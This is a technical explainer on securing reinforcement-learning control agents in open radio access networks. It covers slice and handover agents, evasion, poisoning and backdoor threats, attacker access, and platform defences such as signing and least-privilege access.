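# Security of reinforcement-learning applications in open radio access networks

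## How reinforcement learning controls an open radio access network

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones and other devices to the operator's core network by radio. It consists of base stations, each serving one or more cells, and the software that assigns each device a cell, a part of the spectrum and a power level. For most of the history of mobile networks, operators bought each base station from one supplier as a closed system. An open RAN divides the base station into parts with published interfaces, so that an operator can combine equipment from several suppliers and add control software from others. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, a consortium that five operators founded in 2018, writes the specifications.

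Developers use reinforcement learning to train some of the software that controls an open radio access network. In this method, a program called an agent tries out decisions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. The agent receives measurements from the network and sends back settings without an engineer reviewing them, several times a second in the faster cases. Securing it therefore takes more than protecting servers and passwords. False measurements can cause the agent to leave a group of users with too little capacity, even if nobody has tampered with its code, and false training data can teach it to do so before it is deployed.

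### Base stations, controllers and the interfaces between them

*Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (Hoffmann, Janji and colleagues, 2023) describes how the open design divides a base station's functions among three units. The radio unit contains the radio-frequency electronics and handles beamforming and the lowest layer of signal processing. The distributed unit does the rest of the signal processing and contains the scheduler, which allocates radio capacity moment by moment. The central unit manages each device's connection, including the signalling for moving it to another cell, and passes user traffic towards the core network. In the specifications, a phone or other device is called user equipment (UE), and the smallest unit of capacity the scheduler can allocate is a physical resource block (PRB).

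Two software platforms, called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), sit above these units and host the applications that steer them. The near-real-time controller works in loops of 10 ms to 1 s and hosts applications known as xApps. The non-real-time controller belongs to the operator's management platform, works in loops longer than 1 s and hosts rApps. In practice rApps act at intervals of minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). One near-real-time controller can reach hundreds of central and distributed units, according to *ColO-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2021), so an xApp can steer a large part of the network. The xApp and the controller can come from different companies. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run inside the central or distributed unit and act within 10 ms.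 The specifications do not yet treat dApps as a regular tier of control, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

The E2 interface carries measurements from the central and distributed units to the near-real-time controller, and commands back to those units. The measurements, here called KPIs, include throughput, load and signal strength. A set of "service models" defines what E2 may carry. One covers the measurements a base station can report, and another covers the operations it will accept. An xApp can read or change only what the service models include. The A1 interface carries policies, supplementary information and machine-learning models from the non-real-time controller to the near-real-time one. A third interface, O1, carries measurements in bulk to the management platform, where they accumulate as training data.

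The near-real-time controller also contains a shared data layer, a database that several xApps read and write. One xApp can process measurements and store the result for another to use. This saves work, but an agent may then act on data that a different supplier's software handled last, which is one of several points where someone could alter the data.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats control as a cycle. At step *t*, the network is in state *s*ₜ, the agent chooses an action *a*ₜ, a reward *r*ₜ follows, and the network moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. The policy, π, maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each action. The formal model of this cycle is a Markov decision process, which Lu and colleagues define by a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that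 the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Training does not aim at the largest immediate reward. It aims at the largest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight future rewards get. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the agent makes a decision every 250 ms, a reward ten seconds away is 40 steps off and carries about two thirds of the weight of an immediate one.

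The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ an action available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the highest. Q-learning estimates them in a table, moving one entry a little towards the right-hand side of the equation after each step. A deep Q-network puts a neural network in place of the table, since no table could list every combination of load and signal strength.

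Other methods adjust the policy directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Lu and colleagues find widely used in this field, makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. It also clips each update to limit how much the policy can change at once. One part of the neural network, the "actor", selects actions. Another part, the "critic", estimates how good the current state is, and PPO compares the outcome with this estimate.

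A real mobile network fits this scheme only roughly. Measurements reach the controller after sampling, averaging and a transport delay, so the agent works from an observation, a partial and slightly old picture of the state. Lu and colleagues conclude that an agent on the near-real-time controller faces a partially observable process in practice. This also matters for security, because an agent that never sees the true state cannot directly check a false observation against it.

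### One decision about slices

A slice is a share of the network reserved for one kind of service or customer. Setting the size of each slice is a standard task for an xApp, and several published agents learned it from the same public dataset. Polese and colleagues recorded the data on Colosseum, a wireless emulator with 256 software-defined radios, half of which reproduce how signals fade and scatter between the others. They ran seven base stations with 42 users and collected more than 73 hours of performance traces. Every base station offered three slices: one for broadband traffic such as video, one for sensors and other machines, and one for services that need very short delays.

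Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, used this dataset to build a slice-allocation agent. Each cell in the dataset has a 10 MHz channel, which gives 50 PRBs to allocate. A broadband user draws a constant 4 Mbit/s, a machine about 30 kbit/s and a low-delay user about 10 kbit/s.

In each cycle, the base station gathers KPIs for each device and aggregates them over 250 ms. These include the number of connected devices, buffered data, throughput, channel quality, and the PRBs that devices requested and received. The base station sends these figures over E2 to the xApp, which scales them and feeds a selection into a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The neural network returns a probability for each of 21 possible allocations. Each allocation gives every slice between 3 and 42 PRBs, with at most 50 in total. The xApp sends the chosen allocation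 back over E2, the scheduler applies it, and the next 250 ms of measurements show the result.

The reward is the number of PRBs granted divided by the number requested, summed over the three slices. The slices have equal weight, although one broadband user generates more than a hundred times the traffic of one machine. If the broadband slice requests 36 PRBs and gets 30, while the other two get all they request, the ratios are 0.83, 1 and 1, and the reward is 2.83 out of a possible 3. If the agent then cuts the broadband slice to 3 PRBs, its ratio falls to 0.08 and the reward to 2.08. Broadband customers lose nine tenths of their capacity, but an operator who watches only the reward sees it fall by about a quarter.

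Lacava and colleagues trained the agent with PPO and offline, which is to say on the recorded data and not on a running network. The O-RAN specifications require an offline phase before deployment, to keep an untrained agent from causing outages. Polese and colleagues break the whole process into five steps:

1. Collect measurements from the network under many configurations.
2. Choose the inputs, the settings to control and the learning algorithm.
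3. Train the model, then test it on data it has not seen.
4. Package it as an xApp and store it in the operator's catalogue.
5. Start it on the near-real-time controller, where it begins to act.

In 2021 Polese and colleagues thought that even large operators might be unable to set aside part of a commercial network for training, because they lacked ways to separate testing from paid service. This difficulty remains. Lu and colleagues report that researchers still train mostly in simulators, emulators and digital twins (software copies of a network), with some direct training on small physical testbeds. Operators also increasingly need synthetic data and digital twins because their own data is fragmented, according to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments!* (2026).

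If the logs used for offline training contain few examples of an action, the neural network must estimate that action's value from little data, and Lu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be far too high. Further training on the target radio network helps. Polese and colleagues found that it adapted an agent to local conditions, though service temporarily worsened while the agent explored.

Polese and colleagues put an autoencoder, a network that compresses the measurements, in front of their earlier agents to cope with missing or irregular data. Lacava and colleagues removed the autoencoder from their agent so that they could trace an altered input directly to the decision it produced. Their results may therefore not carry over unchanged to an agent that still has one.

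### Choosing a cell for each phone

Handover is the transfer of a device from one cell to another. Conventionally, a fixed rule triggers it when a neighbouring cell's signal has been stronger than the current cell's by a set margin for a set time. A handover agent replaces or tunes this rule.

A reinforcement-learning agent that controls handovers typically observes the signal strength that each phone measures from its own and nearby cells (reference signal received power, or RSRP), how busy those cells are, how the phone is moving and which handovers it has recently made. The agent then picks a target cell or, in some designs, adjusts the signal margin that triggers a handover so that phones are more likely to move to a less busy cell. Lu and colleagues list the usual components of the reward: evenly spread load, successful handovers, low delay, and few "ping-pong" transfers, in which a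 phone bounces between two cells. The number of inputs changes as phones come and go, so some agents represent cells and phones as a graph.

*Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related agent that adapts the parameters phones use to select and reselect a cell. Operators today mostly set these parameters by hand, based on experience, and rarely adapt them to changing conditions.

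RSRP readings come from the phones. Part of the evidence behind every such decision thus originates on devices that the operator does not control.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack alters a trained agent's observations, without changing its policy, so that it makes bad decisions. For example, if the reports sent to the slice agent understated the broadband traffic waiting in the buffers, a sound policy could still allocate few resources to broadband. The alteration may be random noise or a small change computed to push the neural network towards a particular output. The attack is white-box if the attacker computes this change from the model's internals, and black-box if the attacker has no knowledge of them.

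A poisoning attack alters the data or rewards from which the agent learns, which corrupts the resulting policy. An agent trained once, offline, can be poisoned through its dataset or training environment, while one that keeps learning after deployment remains exposed for as long as it learns.

Poisoning can also leave a backdoor in the policy, which is harmful behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the agent allocates capacity correctly. Ordinary acceptance tests are poorly suited to finding a backdoor because they measure performance on ordinary inputs, which may never include the trigger.

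Researchers often score attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent takes the action the attacker wants. This rate doesn't measure the consequences of those actions, which can matter more in a control problem. An agent that misallocates capacity changes the network it will have to manage a moment later, whereas a program that misclassifies one photograph doesn't affect the next one.

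If a user who draws 4 Mbit/s gets no capacity for one of the slice agent's 250 ms cycles, 125 kilobytes are left waiting. The fullest downlink buffer in the dataset, as Lacava and colleagues cleaned it, held about 185 kilobytes, so the backlog would reach that size after about a cycle and a half without capacity. Even if the next observation is accurate, it shows the backlog on top of the usual demand, and perhaps none of the 21 allocations can clear both. A false observation at step *t* changes the action *a*ₜ, which changes the next state *s*ₜ₊₁ and can lower every later reward in the return.

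A handover decision also affects later ones. A phone sent to a weak cell may lose its connection, and the move changes the load on both cells before the agent considers the next phone. A good policy can recover from a poor handover, but its speed of recovery depends on whether training included the resulting states, which may be rare in records of normal operation.

### Commercial use in 2026

Open RAN itself is in commercial service, often in partial form. Brown (2026) surveyed up to 90 mobile operator employees for the research firm Omdia in *Open RAN Operator Survey*. Of these, 13% said their company was actively deploying the architecture and interfaces in its production network, and another 27% said open RAN principles were guiding their company's plans. Large networks built from many vendors' parts remained uncommon. Equipment and chip companies sponsored the survey, so the figures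 are unlikely to be too low. *Multiple operators are “getting their hands dirty” deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026) reports similar accounts from operators at an industry summit in Barcelona, who said that large deployments are under way in stages but are taking longer than many had expected.

AT&T was running a third-party rApp on its live network by July 2025, RCR Wireless News reported. *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) surveyed 50 large operators in January 2026 and was commissioned by Ericsson, which sells such software. The operators expected the volume of automation delivered through rApps to more than triple within two years, and 58% placed themselves at "partial autonomy", the second level on a scale that runs to five. An engineering lead at a North American operator described functions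 that already run without human intervention. For example, when a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to cover the gap.

That could be a learned agent or a fixed rule written by an engineer. The older "self-organising network" tools that rApps are replacing rely heavily on fixed rules. "Autonomous" only means that nobody approves each change, so an assessor has to ask the supplier where the decision rule came from. Market figures also obscure this distinction. *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) gives a forecast of spending that grows by 40% a year through 2030, but the figure combines controllers, management platforms and applications.

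Reinforcement learning has run on operators' networks. Ericsson's undated article *AI* describes two older trials on 4G cells. In Malaga, the operator MásMóvil let an agent adjust the antenna tilt of 127 cells. The agent had trained on a simulator and kept learning from the live network through eight rounds of changes in five weeks. Download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%. Swisscom applied the method to 100 cells in Ticino and cut transmission power by 20%, while throughput rose by 5.5%.

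In the Malaga trial, the agent received live measurements, so false ones could have misled it. For Swisscom's power settings, the agent worked only on a digital twin, and engineers then copied the final values into the network. An attacker in the live network therefore had no feedback loop to exploit at that stage.

The best-documented learned system of 2026 is a scheduler that contains a neural network. In May, Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale commercial trials of it on T-Mobile's live 5G traffic in the United States. According to de Looper's *Ericsson AI in RAN*, the vendor reports roughly 10% better spectral efficiency and up to 15% higher download speeds than rule-based schedulers, and full deployment is planned for the third quarter of 2026. The neural network runs inside the base station and predicts radio conditions. It is neither an xApp nor an rApp, and de Looper does not describe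 it as a reinforcement-learning agent.

Other operators followed with their own results in the autumn. Optus reported gains in link adaptation and coverage on its live network (Blackman, 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*), while SK Telecom cautioned that spreading such functions across several vendors' equipment remains hard. AT&T and Verizon reported improvements in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage (Tomás, 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*). According to Blackman (2026) in *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)*, Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile run closed-loop systems within guardrails that people define.

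Reinforcement-learning xApps, the focus of most of the security research, are further from the market. Deploying and measuring AI inside an xApp was still a research topic in its own right in July 2026, and *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studied it. Attack experiments also stay in the laboratory because any loss of performance on a production network would affect its subscribers. Lacava and colleagues ran theirs on Colosseum for this reason.

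## Working out who can tamper with the agent

An attacker can make an agent misbehave by altering its observations, its training data, its stored policy or the commands it sends. Each of these requires a different kind of access, and a defence against one may be useless against another. For example, encrypting a link cannot correct a report that was false when it left the phone. An assessment therefore starts by tracing the data through the network and noting who handles it at each point.

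### From the radio signal to the agent

Phones measure the signals they receive from base stations, and base stations measure the signals they receive from phones. Anyone with a radio transmitter in range can interfere with these signals, without an account, a contract or a key. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), the threat catalogue of the consortium's security group, includes jamming of reference signals, synchronisation signals and several control channels. Jamming does make the channel worse, so the resulting measurements are accurate, and authentication and encryption cannot detect the attack.

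A phone's owner, or malware on the phone, can also report values that the phone never measured. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) assume that such a device can manipulate its own data and observe the network's decisions about itself, such as a handover. The attacker therefore gets some feedback without seeing the model. An attacker who controls many devices can also create real load. In one scenario in the O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue, an attacker infects many connected devices and reboots all those in one area at once. An agent there would receive correct figures about that load.

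The radio unit passes signals to the distributed unit over the open fronthaul, a link whose high data rate and strict delay limits leave little room for security processing. The yearly security update from O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists MACsec, which encrypts and authenticates Ethernet traffic, as optional for the control, user and timing data on this link. An intruder with access to the cable could disturb the signals, or the clock that both units rely on, before the distributed unit calculates any KPI.

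The distributed and central units then compile the KPIs. Whoever controls these units, whether a partner company that operates shared cells, a software supplier or an intruder, can report any load. The E2 specifications call for IPsec, which encrypts traffic and authenticates the two ends of the link. This lets the near-real-time controller verify which base station sent a report, but not whether the reported figures are true.

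IPsec stops an intruder on the E2 path if it is switched on and the keys are safe. The O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue lists failures that would let the intruder in, including a lack of authentication, integrity checks or replay protection. An assessor needs to see the configuration in use, not just the supplier's statement that the product supports a protection.

More software handles the data inside the controller. Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, describe a design for traffic steering, the choice of a cell for each phone, that involves five xApps and one rApp:

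1. A monitoring xApp collects KPIs over E2 and writes them to the shared data layer.
2. A prediction xApp reads them and estimates the throughput a phone would get from its current cell and from neighbouring ones.
3. An anomaly-detection xApp reads the same database and reports phones that behave unusually.
4. The traffic-steering xApp combines all this with a policy from the rApp and picks an action.
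5. A control xApp turns the action into a command and sends it over E2.

The xApp that decides about a phone therefore relies on three other xApps and an rApp for its inputs. A hostile xApp on the same controller could alter the records between steps 1 and 2, or the prediction between steps 2 and 4. It would need permission to write to the shared data layer or a way to interfere with messages between xApps.

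Dayaratne and colleagues assume that a hostile xApp has read and write access to the database. So does *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), citing a 2024 study by the O-RAN security group that noted that such databases lacked robust authentication or authorisation. The 2026 security update now lists mutual authentication and least-privilege authorisation as mandatory for programming interfaces. Software can lag behind a specification, so whether a particular controller enforces these requirements on its database should be tested.

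Lacava and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who alters data before it enters the database and one who alters it as a benign xApp reads it. A check that runs only when data enters would miss the second. The O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue adds that if xApp identifiers are not unique and trusted, a hostile xApp can use a legitimate one's identifier, and the operator may be unable to trace actions to the right application.

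Dayaratne and colleagues argue that a hostile xApp is a more plausible threat than jammers or fake base-station units because it costs very little. They compare it to malicious apps that get into the iOS and Android stores despite the checks there. The comparison is only partly convincing, because millions of phone users install apps with little thought, while an operator selects a small number of xApps and has to integrate each one. An attacker using an xApp therefore spends less than one using a jammer, but has to get through the operator's procurement process.

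### From the agent back to the scheduler

The agent's command travels back through some of the same components, so anyone who controls the control xApp, the E2 link or the base station can change it after the agent has made a good decision. The O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue treats this as an attack on output integrity. The altered values may be out of range, which can cause an outage, or they may favour or disadvantage a group of subscribers. Testing the policy would not reveal the tampering, because the policy is sound. To detect it, an operator would have to compare the agent's logged decisions with the settings the scheduler applied.

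A hostile xApp can also send a command that conflicts with the agent's, without altering the agent's own command. Which decisions belong to the controller and which to the base station depends on the xApps installed and the functions that the base station exposes. The catalogue describes an xApp that provokes decisions that conflict with the base station's to deny service.

### The training data and the finished policy

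Training follows a slower path. Habler and colleagues describe it as a chain of stores and servers: a data lake for raw records, a data host that extracts and checks them, a feature store for the prepared inputs, a training host, the model catalogue, and a serving host that runs the finished model. The serving host also handles any learning after deployment.

They then assess how much of this chain each of six kinds of actor can reach. The developer of an xApp or rApp controls only that application's container, so the danger depends on the application's role. The developer of the controller's own software can compromise every application on it. Suppliers of the container platform or hardware can reach everything on their products, including training data and models. The last two actors are the phones and the third parties that provide data or ready-made models.

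An attacker could tamper with the agent through a company on this list even if the company is honest. Habler and colleagues treat suppliers as possible routes for outsiders, who range from amateurs to states. They cite the SolarWinds and Log4j incidents, in which attackers reached their victims through widely used software.

What an attacker can reach also depends on where the operator places each part of the chain. Habler and colleagues list five deployment scenarios, which differ in type of learning and required speed. A developer of the near-real-time controller's software can reach the training data in one scenario, but only the prepared inputs in two others. Two operators who buy the same xApp may therefore face different attackers.

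Habler and colleagues also match attacks to the access and knowledge they require. For evasion, an attacker who knows the model and its training data fully can calculate alterations directly. An attacker who can query the model and see its confidence scores needs only a general idea of its task. An attacker with even less access can work out alterations on a substitute model trained on similar data, because alterations that mislead one model often mislead another. Keeping the model secret is thus a weak defence, especially for the slice agents that researchers trained on a public dataset. For poisoning, both methods they analyse require permission to write to the training data. Restricting that permission protects an operator more than keeping the algorithm secret.

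The 2022 text is inconsistent about third-party data or model providers. It defines them as having full knowledge and control of the training set, the training process and the model, but its summary table lists them as having no more knowledge or control than a phone. An assessor who used the table without the definition would rank a hostile vendor among the weakest attackers.

Reinforcement learning also fits the scheme imperfectly. Habler and colleagues list it among the types of learning that the architecture supports, but their kinds of data access include training labels but not rewards. The slice agent described earlier has no labels, and its reward depends on two KPIs, the PRBs requested and granted. If such an agent kept learning on live data, a person who falsified those KPIs would corrupt both its observation and its reward. An assessor should therefore add a line for the reward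 and trace each quantity in it back to its source. The journal version, *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (April 2025), keeps the general plan of threats, countermeasures and a tool for ranking risks.

### Machine learning in the industry's threat model

The O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue covers the whole network, from cables to cloud software. Each full entry gives a description, the type of threat, the weaknesses that make it possible and the assets it affects. Version 5, from 2025, contains 37 entries on machine learning in 12 groups. Several bear directly on a reinforcement-learning agent:

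- **Poisoned data.** An attacker with a compromised data source needs to know only the model's inputs and outputs. One who knows the algorithm and its settings can poison the data slowly, which makes detection very hard.
- **Altered models.** Someone with access to the parameter file, the code that runs the model or the code that trains it changes the behaviour there.
- **Supply chain.** A model arrives with a dormant backdoor, or a software library or processor brings the weakness in.
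- **Manipulated feedback.** The attacker alters the signals that a deployed model uses to improve itself.

None of the 37 entries mentions reinforcement learning or rewards, although the one on feedback comes closest to reward poisoning. None covers how one bad decision changes the state from which the agent makes the next. The entry on evasion is a single sentence about tampering with inputs while the model runs, though another entry also mentions adversarial inputs at deployment. The other groups deal largely with stolen models and leaked training data, which matter to suppliers and subscribers but do not by themselves make an agent misallocate capacity.

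The catalogue has changed quickly. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) announced version 9 in July. Version 9 revises the links between some AI threats and the assets they affect, and its risk assessment now accounts for the risk that remains after an operator has applied the security requirements. The European standards body ETSI published version 3 in June 2025 as *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025). A supplier who cites the ETSI edition may be working from a text six versions old, so an assessor should ask for the version number.

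The catalogue is informative and sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot comply with it either. The requirements are in a separate specification. The 2026 security update lists that specification's controls for machine learning, including model integrity, secure data sourcing, prevention of data poisoning, adversarial training and explainable models, but does not describe them. "Adversarial training" could mean a thorough programme against realistic attacks or a token exercise, so the assessor has to find out which attacks the supplier used and how well the agent performed afterwards.

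The group also has other priorities for now. *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* reports that 60% of the risks found by 2024 concerned denial of service and performance. For 2026, the group planned security assurance specifications for the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management platform, but not for the near-real-time controller or individual xApps.

### Whether data alone is enough

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers deserves the most attention. Lacava and colleagues distinguish a strong attacker from a weak one. The strong attacker controls the training and has full access to the model, for example as a vendor who sells a finished xApp through a marketplace. The weak attacker cannot access the model, but can alter the data and KPIs that the agent receives while it trains in a compromised environment.

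They consider the weak attacker unlikely in an open RAN. Agents must first train offline, so online training only fine-tunes a model that has already learned its task, and an outsider has little chance to interfere with live training. They see the vendor as the serious threat because operators will buy many applications from third parties. They tested only the strong attacker and left the weak one to future studies.

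The argument works against an attacker who needs a live training loop. It is less persuasive against one who alters stored records before training starts, because offline training relies on such records. Lacava and colleagues trained on a public dataset, and they mention poisoning an open dataset as a possible route. They also discuss how an attacker would keep altered values plausible so that nobody removes the dataset from a marketplace. Offline training gives the operator time to inspect the data but doesn't guarantee an inspection.

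Other work also considers attackers who can tamper only with data. The O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue describes an attacker who controls only a compromised data source, and Dayaratne and colleagues include attacks that poison training data through the shared data layer. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* also assumes an attacker who manipulates data without controlling the model. However, that data is in the controller's shared database, so the paper is better evidence for the risk from a hostile xApp than from a poisoned training archive.

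An attacker who can only edit a file before training is easier to imagine than Lacava and colleagues suggest, but may do less harm than a vendor could. One of the two attack methods they tested adapts the rewards after each completed training episode, which this attacker cannot do. Success rates measured for a vendor are therefore a poor guide to what a data supplier could achieve.

The operator may also be unable to tell the two cases apart. If an honest vendor unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset, the operator receives a corrupted policy with a valid digital signature. The signature, which the specifications require, would also be valid if the vendor had added a backdoor on purpose, because it shows only who issued the xApp and that nobody has changed it since. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) accordingly lists the procurement of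 outside xApps, rApps and models among the gaps in current guidance. It also recommends that operators define precisely what each component may do once installed.

An attacker using a backdoor needs access twice, first during training and later to make the trigger appear in the agent's observations. A vendor with no presence in the network would need help from someone with access to the E2 path or the shared data layer. Protecting the live data path therefore gives some defence even against a dishonest vendor. The defence is incomplete because a model provider may also control some phones, as Habler and colleagues assume, and phones can influence the KPIs without breaking into anything.

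### rApps, the non-real-time controller and A1

There is little evidence on rApps, and most of it consists of threat lists that describe scenarios without measuring their effects. Most attack research concerns xApps, although rApps are further along in commercial use. Dayaratne and colleagues study only attacks by a hostile xApp, even though an rApp does the long-term monitoring and writes the policies in their traffic-steering design.

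Attacks on and by rApps are serious enough to include in an assessment. An rApp exchanges data with the non-real-time controller over an interface called R1. The O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue describes an attacker who modifies an rApp's data request so that it receives the wrong dataset, or who alters the data during delivery. Without checks, the rApp would act on that data. A hostile rApp could interfere with model training, A1 policies and the supplementary information that A1 carries. Where the non-real-time controller trains the models, these attacks also endanger agents that later run as xApps.

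According to the catalogue, an intruder in the non-real-time controller could create a false A1 policy aimed at one phone, a group of phones or an entire cell. The policy would stay in force until someone changed or deleted it, or until the near-real-time controller restarted. An intruder who falsifies KPIs, by contrast, has to keep falsifying them, in every 250 ms cycle for the slice agent. A single false policy could mislead an xApp for days, even though every measurement the xApp received was correct.

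Even without an attacker, rApps can do harm by conflicting with each other. Two rApps may ask for different values of the same parameter, or change different parameters with opposite effects. In the least visible case, their changes have no obvious connection but make overall network performance worse. The catalogue calls these conflicts hard to mitigate because nobody can observe the dependencies. This makes deliberate sabotage easy to mistake for poor coordination. By July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE had published a first technical report on conflicts over R1 and a second version of its study on conflicting A1 policies. Both documents analyse the problem and recommend solutions.

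The 2026 security update specifies encryption, mutual authentication and authorisation for both A1 and R1. These controls keep outsiders away from the interfaces, but they would not block policies from an authorised rApp whose agent had learned from poisoned data, because the rApp would have valid credentials.

### Attackers and the defences that apply

An operator can adapt the table below to a particular agent by deleting the rows that its deployment rules out and naming a company or role in each remaining row.

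| Attacker | Access needed | What the attacker alters | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a radio transmitter | Radio range only | The channel itself, and through it accurate measurements | Training under interference; detection at run time; fallback to simpler rules |
| Compromised phone or group of phones | Control of the devices | Reported signal strength; real traffic and load | Comparison with other phones and with the base station's own measurements; robust training |
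| Dishonest or compromised cell operator | Control of a distributed or central unit | KPIs at their source; commands on arrival | Comparison between cells; audit of the settings applied |
| Intruder on the E2 path | A position on the link, plus missing protection or stolen keys | KPIs and commands in transit | Encryption, authentication and replay protection |
| Hostile xApp | Installation on the near-real-time controller, plus excessive permissions | Shared records, messages between xApps, competing commands | Vetting; least-privilege access; conflict control |
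| Hostile rApp or intruder in the non-real-time controller | Installation there, or stolen credentials | A1 policies, supplementary information, training data, stored models | Authorisation; checks on policies; limits on the agent's actions |
| Data supplier | Ability to write to records before training | Training data and any rewards calculated from them | Records of origin; data checks; tests of the finished policy |
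| Vendor that trains the policy | Control of the training process | The policy, including any backdoor | Independent tests for hidden behaviour; limits on the agent's actions |
| Supplier of controller software, container platform or hardware | Control of a layer beneath the agent | Anything that runs on that layer | Supply-chain checks; limits enforced on separate equipment |

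## Securing the platform and the data path

Many of the attackers described so far need either an identity that the controller accepts or a position on one of its links. Conventional security controls can deny them both, and add very little delay on the E2 link. For a learned agent, protecting data from alteration in transit (integrity) matters more than keeping it secret.

### Admitting an application

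Before an xApp runs, the operator loads its package onto the controller, a step called onboarding, and gives the xApp an identity and permissions. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 security update requires the vendor to sign the package and the operator's management platform to check the signature. The vendor computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the package changes, and signs it with a private key. The platform recomputes the digest and checks the signature with the matching public key.

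The vendor's signature on the application package stops an attacker who swaps or edits the package between vendor and operator, but not a dishonest vendor or an intruder who reaches the vendor's build system before signing. If the operator retrains the policy or receives it separately over A1, the neural network's weights are not in the signed package and need their own signature.

Each delivery must also include a signed list of the software components inside it. When someone discovers a flaw in a common library, the operator can use this list to see which xApps contain that library. The list covers only code, so it doesn't help trace poisoned training data.

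An attacker with installation rights could reinstall a flawed version of the software after the vendor has fixed it, if the old version's signature is still valid. Version 15 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE security requirements, announced in July 2026, strengthens the rules on unauthorised installation and on failed updates and rollbacks.

A running xApp must prove its identity when it calls the controller's programming interfaces. The requirements specify mutual TLS 1.3, in which both sides present certificates, although the 2025 edition still accepted TLS 1.2. They also specify OAuth 2.0, in which the caller holds a token that lists what it may do. Together these controls shut out software without valid credentials. They also make it much harder for a hostile xApp to pose as a legitimate one, as long as each application's private key is stored where the others cannot read it. They do not stop an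 admitted xApp from misbehaving within its permissions.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) uses the O-RAN specifications as a baseline and covers the further evidence an operator should see before a third-party application runs, mainly on onboarding, identity, authorisation and isolation at run time. An assessor would therefore need to see an installation rejected and a request refused, because a certificate in a configuration file does not show that the controller checks it.

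### Limiting access to the shared data layer

In the traffic-steering design that Dayaratne and colleagues describe, only the monitoring xApp needs to write measurements to the shared data layer. The prediction and anomaly-detection xApps need to read them, and only the control xApp needs to send commands over E2. If the controller restricts each xApp to the access it needs, a hostile xApp that the operator installed for another purpose, such as saving energy, cannot change the agent's observations in the database without first taking over the monitoring xApp.

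Read access to the database should also be limited. Dayaratne and colleagues explain that a hostile xApp could collect a model's inputs and outputs from the database and use them to build a substitute model for preparing evasion attacks. Read access could also reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

Database permissions do not cover messages that xApps send to each other directly. A message router inside the controller forwards these according to routing tables. Dayaratne and colleagues report that an xApp could flood the router with subscription requests, which would keep other xApps from getting data, or exploit missing sender authentication to distribute false routing tables. The agent might then receive its throughput predictions from an impostor. Authenticating routing updates would block the second attack. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) recommends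 countering floods by capping subscriptions and messages at E2 and checking each sender's identity where E2 enters the controller.

Cryptography can also hide the records from the database itself. Lin, Bhargav and Chiejina (2024), in *ZT-RIC*, propose that the base station encrypt its data with inner-product functional encryption, which lets the holder of a key for a weight vector *w* compute the weighted sum ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ from an encrypted observation *x* without learning *x*. Neural networks begin by computing weighted sums of their inputs, so an xApp can work from encrypted measurements. This protects subscribers against an xApp that reads too much. Hiding a record's contents does not prove who wrote it, so an operator would still need write permissions or signed records to keep out false ones.

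### Flaws in the reference controller

A specification only helps if the software follows it. Researchers from the security company Trend Micro, its affiliate CTOne and the National Taiwan University of Science and Technology tested the O-RAN Software Community's open-source reference implementation of the near-real-time controller. Salim and Lin report in *Open RAN* that a single xApp could disrupt E2 for the whole controller in several ways.

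One flaw caused the component that terminates E2 to crash when a base station or an xApp sent it a message out of the expected order. The second flaw was missing access control, which let any xApp call a management function that shut down all E2 services. The researchers also found that an xApp could impersonate the E2 termination component on the controller's internal network and redirect its traffic.

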